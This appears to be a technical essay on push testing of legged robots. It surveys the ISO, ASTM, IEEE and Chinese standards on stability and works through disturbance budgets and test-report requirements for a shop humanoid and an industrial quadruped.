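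Whether a teenager's kick counts as foreseeable misuse is more debatable. The definition refers to *use* of the machine, and somebody who kicks a robot to damage it isn't using it in any ordinary sense. But ISO 12100 mentions children, someone kicked the delivery robot in Philadelphia within 18 days, and a teenager who kicks a robot for fun is not clearly different from a customer who shoves it out of curiosity.

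Whether the kick legally counts as misuse or vandalism may not matter much, because a risk assessment also has to consider outside influences on the machine, and a robot that topples onto a toddler does the same harm either way. It is reasonable to treat the kick as foreseeable but allow the robot to fall, provided the fall hurts nobody.

An attack with a tool is loosely predictable, since someone in Moscow has already hit a robot with a baseball bat. But keeping the robot upright during such an attack would protect hardly anyone. The manufacturer should instead assess what a damaged robot might do, such as catch fire after the bat punctures its battery or swing its arms after losing a sensor. The Machinery Regulation does mention malicious acts by third parties, but in its requirements for control systems, so the provision fits hacking better than physical attack.

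### What the standards fix

ISO 13482, on personal care robots, is the published standard that comes closest to covering a shop robot. It requires that the design minimise instability due to failure or reasonably foreseeable misuse, as quoted in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE. For stability, the standard refers to wheelchair standards, which do not cover a machine that balances by stepping. A revision, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), extends to service robots on commercial premises but was still unpublished in April 2026.

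A companion document, ISO/TR 23482-1 (ISO, 2020), contains test methods for these robots. Its stability tests cover braking, acceleration, turning on slopes, steps and gaps, but none of the headings names a push test. The manufacturer chooses the tests and their parameters based on its own risk assessment. When the document was published, few laboratories had tried the methods, and there had been no formal comparison between laboratories.

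The default test conditions also make the test easier for the robot. The battery is full, and the floor has a friction coefficient of 0.75 to 1.0 unless the manufacturer specifies otherwise. The long recovery step calculated earlier would hold on that floor but slip on any of the wet ceramic tiles. The document includes a separate test for slippery environments, which a manufacturer can use if its risk assessment shows a need for it.

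ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, will deal more specifically with robots that need active control to stay upright. It was a committee draft in mid-2026, and a European version has been in preparation since January, according to DIN (2026), the German standards body. Its scope includes misuse that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee, but only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it does not cover a humanoid in a shop open to the public.

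Even some industrial robots fall partly outside the draft's scope, because it does not cover hazards related to underground use, potentially explosive surroundings or nuclear environments. Frey and colleagues describe four-legged robots working in mines, on offshore oil and gas platforms and at nuclear sites.

The only proposal devoted to pushes is WK86916, from the standards organisation ASTM. ASTM's *New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robots* (2023) lists Bowen Weng, who worked on the ram tests on Digit, as technical contact. Weng told ASTM (2023) that the goal is a detailed way to measure whether a legged robot can walk without falling over. Work began in June 2023, but the entry listed no ballot in early 2026. If finished, the standard would probably settle the method for pushing a robot before there is agreement on how hard to push.

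The stability chapter of the IEEE report explains why a limit is difficult to set. Industrial robot standards measure the reliability of a safety function in dangerous failures per hour. A common requirement, performance level d, allows fewer than one such failure per million hours. A shop robot that has 20 contacts in a ten-hour day and falls in one of every 1,000 would fall every 500 hours, 2,000 times as often as that limit. Not every fall is dangerous, and such a fall may happen when every component works properly, so the hourly figure measures the wrong thing. Prather and Keller recommend success rates on defined tasks as well.

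The IEEE study group's examples include a test that pushes and pulls a standing robot on flat, sloping and uneven surfaces and measures the largest force, the sway and the recovery time. The group leaves the pass mark to the user and the application. Its report is not a standard. In September 2025, *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards* (Oitzman, 2025) reported that the group's lead, Aaron Prather, expected the standards work to take another 18 to 36 months, which would put publication between March 2027 and September 2028.

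In 2026 ISO published ISO 18646-5, a standard for the performance of legged robots. It covers stairs, slopes and obstacles, according to CCTV's *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布* (2026), which does not mention pushes. BSI's *Robotics. Performance criteria and related test methods for service robots* states that the standard is not intended for verifying safety requirements.

China has gone furthest in setting numbers. Its first six national humanoid standards take effect on 1 April 2027. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) lists some of their values: a stable walking speed of at least 1 m/s on flat ground without a load, at least 200 updates a second on the state of the robot's body, and a recommended maximum speed of 0.5 m/s near people. The reported values include none for pushes, but one of the six standards specifies a simulation platform with common scenes and rules, which could be a good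 place for a shared push test.

Five further Chinese standards, issued in November 2026, cover intelligence ratings, components and training, according to 中金在线's *工信部发布5项人形机器人标准* (2026). More may follow. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that a government draft proposes at least 100 key standards by 2028, including methods for testing capabilities. Work has also begun on a national series of standards for humanoid test methods, according to the headline of Securities Times's *人形机器人试验方法系列国家标准编制工作启动*.

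| Document | Status | What it fixes for pushes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | Published 2014, under revision | Neither: a general duty to minimise instability |
| ISO/TR 23482-1 | Published 2020 | Neither: methods for other stability tests |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft, mid-2026 | Neither in the public summary |
| ISO 18646-5 | Published 2026 | Neither in public descriptions |
| ASTM WK86916 | Proposed 2023, no ballot listed | A method, once finished |
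| IEEE study group report | Published 2025, not a standard | An outline of a method, no number |
| Six Chinese national standards | In force from April 2027 | Neither in published reports, but numbers for walking |

### A worked budget for a shop

Until a standard specifies the numbers, a manufacturer or operator has to write its own budget. The example below takes its impulses from the measurements and estimates in earlier sections, but its frequencies and pass marks are invented.

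A 35 kg humanoid, 1.27 m tall, greets customers in an electronics shop for ten hours a day. It carries nothing and walks at up to 0.5 m/s on level tiles. The floor within 2 m of it is clear of furniture, and staff keep it away from stairs. The shop admits children, and nobody supervises every customer.

| Contact | Impulse | Velocity change | Basis | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow brush by an adult | 8 N·s | 0.24 m/s | Two-body formula | Stay upright in place |
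| Edge of a swinging door | 10 N·s | 0.28 m/s | Two-body formula | Stay upright in place |
| Punch, untrained man | 21 N·s | 0.6 m/s | Adamec and colleagues, corrected for a robot that moves away | May step or touch a support |
| Adult walks into the standing robot | 33 N·s | 0.95 m/s | Two-body formula | May step or touch a support |
| Running child | 44 N·s | 1.25 m/s | Two-body formula | May step or touch a support |
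| Adult and robot walk into each other | 45 N·s | 1.3 m/s | Two-body formula, closing speed 1.9 m/s | May step or touch a support |
| Two-handed shove, average man | 47 N·s | 1.35 m/s | Force from Nolan and colleagues, 0.2 s assumed | May step or touch a support |
| Front kick | 78 N·s | 2.2 m/s | Foot speed and leg mass from Vagner and colleagues | May fall without harm |
| Long shove, average man | 83 N·s | 2.4 m/s | Force from Nolan and colleagues, 0.35 s assumed | May fall without harm |
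| Child hangs from an arm | Steady load | – | Weight of a 25 kg child | May fall without harm |
| Baseball bat, vehicle, group dragging the robot | – | – | No measurement | Out of scope for balance |

The boundaries between the results depend partly on the robot's body. In the pendulum model, with a foot edge at 0.1 m and steps of 0.3 s, the robot can absorb at most 13 N·s without stepping and 51 N·s with any number of steps. The average man's short shove is just below 51 N·s, and a step in the wrong place would use up the margin.

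The results of the push tests compared earlier differ too much to show whether current controllers meet the requirement. If no controller can withstand the shove on the actual robot, the shop has to move that shove to the "may fall" group.

Between 47 N·s and 100 N·s, the top of the estimated range for a well-executed front kick, the robot is allowed to fall. The tester surrounds it with dummies, including one the size of a small child, and records every contact. Prather and Keller describe a possible danger zone with a radius equal to the robot's height. In a shop, the person who shoves the robot is always inside that zone, and anyone standing behind it, in the direction of the fall, may be too. Prather and Keller also note that nobody knows how the contact limits for robot arms apply to humanoids, so the pass mark for "without harm" is the least certain number in the budget.

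The hanging child is easy to overlook because it involves no push. The robot weighs 343 N and the child 245 N. If the robot's centre of mass is 0.1 m inside the edge of its feet, the robot falls towards the child once the child hangs more than $343 \times 0.1 / 245 = 0.14$ m outside that edge, unless the robot leans away or steps. A reasonable requirement is that the robot detects the load and lowers itself slowly.

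The balance test doesn't cover an attack with a bat, but the risk assessment still does, along with the battery and the shop's plan for calling security.

**Limits on sequences.** Each contact keeps a duration and height that suit it, so the adversary can't deliver a shove in 5 milliseconds or a walking bump at the ankle. The budget also contains these limits:

- Contacts within any three seconds may add up to 47 N·s in tests where the robot has to stay on its feet, and to 100 N·s where it may fall. Three recovery steps take about one second, so the robot has time to settle before the allowance renews.
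- The same person needs at least one second between pushes, and three seconds to push from the opposite side. Both values are judgements.
- The adversary sees only the robot's posture and footsteps, with a delay of a quarter of a second.
- A steady force may reach 30 N for a minute while the robot stands in place. Up to 90 N, the highest reading on the Beijing underground at rush hour, the robot may step away from the pressure.

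**Limits on combinations.** Suppose the robot receives one contact between 13 and 47 N·s a week, and spills leave its patch of floor wet 2% of the time. If the two are independent, they coincide about once a year, which is too often to ignore. The robot may then fall, because the hardest of these contacts require more grip than wet tiles provide. If a knee is also too hot for full torque 1% of the time, all three coincide once in 96 years. One shop could leave that combination out of its tests, but a manufacturer with 100 robots should expect it about once a year. Every run should include low battery voltage, since the recovery itself can cause it.

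With 20 light contacts a day, a robot with a 1% fall rate would fall about every five days. To pass with a limit of one such fall a year, its fall rate has to stay below one in 7,300, and the tester needs about 21,900 random runs without a fall to show this with 95% confidence. That is feasible only in simulation, with a smaller set of physical tests to check the simulator. For the weekly harder contact, a limit of 5% means two or three falls a year, and 59 runs without a fall are enough. If the shop later counts one such contact a day, 5% would mean a fall about every 20 days, and the limit would have to change.

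### The same exercise on a fenced industrial site

Now take a four-legged robot that weighs 50 kg and inspects pipes on a fenced site. Trained workers share the site with it, and no customers or children do. These are the main changes:

| Entry | Humanoid in the shop | Four-legged robot on the site |
|---|---|---|
| Walking adult | 33 N·s, may step | 42 N·s (0.84 m/s), may step |
| Running child | 44 N·s, may step | Removed because of the fence |
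| Deliberate shove | 47 N·s, may step | 47 N·s (0.94 m/s), may step |
| Front kick | 78 N·s, may fall | 86 N·s (1.7 m/s), may fall |
| Vehicle | Out of scope | Out of scope: about 98 N·s from a 3-tonne forklift at 2 m/s |
| Ground | Level tiles, some spills | Workplace stairs, gravel and oil: has to stay upright |

The shove stays in the budget because a worker in a hurry may use a foot to push a stopped robot out of a passage, the kind of shortcut that ISO 12100 describes. A deliberate kick is less likely among identifiable colleagues, but the fence does not rule it out.

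The humanoid's boundaries of 13 and 47 N·s don't apply to this robot, because its four feet support the body over a larger area and its legs are shorter. The tester has to derive new boundaries, one set for sideways pushes and another for pushes along the body, so the results in the table are provisional.

The budget leaves out forklift collisions, because a robot that survives the first impact may still end up under the wheels. Speed limits and separate lanes are better protection. The site can also forbid workers to pass the robot while it climbs stairs. That rule removes most bumps on stairs from the budget, but only while people follow it, so the budget has to state the rule.

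This budget gives many more runs to ground conditions and faults than to contact with people, because ground and faults were the main problems for the four-legged robots in the research mine. Testing mostly with shoves would prepare a robot poorly for that kind of site.

### What the test report has to state

Another team can repeat a test only if it can rebuild the robot's condition, the disturbance and the rule for counting falls. ISO/TR 23482-1 includes a clause on test reports and example forms, which are a useful starting point. For an adversarial push test, the report needs at least the following:

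- The robot's mass, height and centre of mass, its hardware and controller versions, battery charge, joint temperatures, load, and any tether.
- The floor's slope and friction, the instrument that measured the friction, and the free space on each side.
- For every push, the impulse, duration, shape of the force over time, peak force, direction and point of contact. With a ram or pendulum, this includes its mass and its speed before and after impact.
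- Whether the timing was random or the adversary chose it, and the robot's step phase at contact.
- The full disturbance budget, with a source for each limit or the word "assumed".
- What the adversary could observe, its delay, the search method, the number of training runs, and the random seeds. The team should also publish the sequences that caused falls, because a second search may not find them again.
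- The definition of a fall and how long the team watched after each push.
- The number of trials and falls at each size of push, including aborted trials, and the rule for stopping early.
- Any pushes that the team classed as unrecoverable, with the evidence and the results.

"Withstood a 47 N·s shove" meets almost none of these requirements. A usable entry would look more like this invented example. The robot was pushed on the upper back, at a height of 0.95 m, with an impulse of 47 N·s delivered as a half sine wave over 0.2 s with a peak of 369 N. The pushes came at random moments while it walked at 0.5 m/s on dry tiles. It fell in 3 of 120 trials, with a fall defined as any contact between the floor and a part other than the feet or hands. The fall rate of 2.5% is below the 5% limit, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 7%, so the team would need more trials before it could claim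 a pass.
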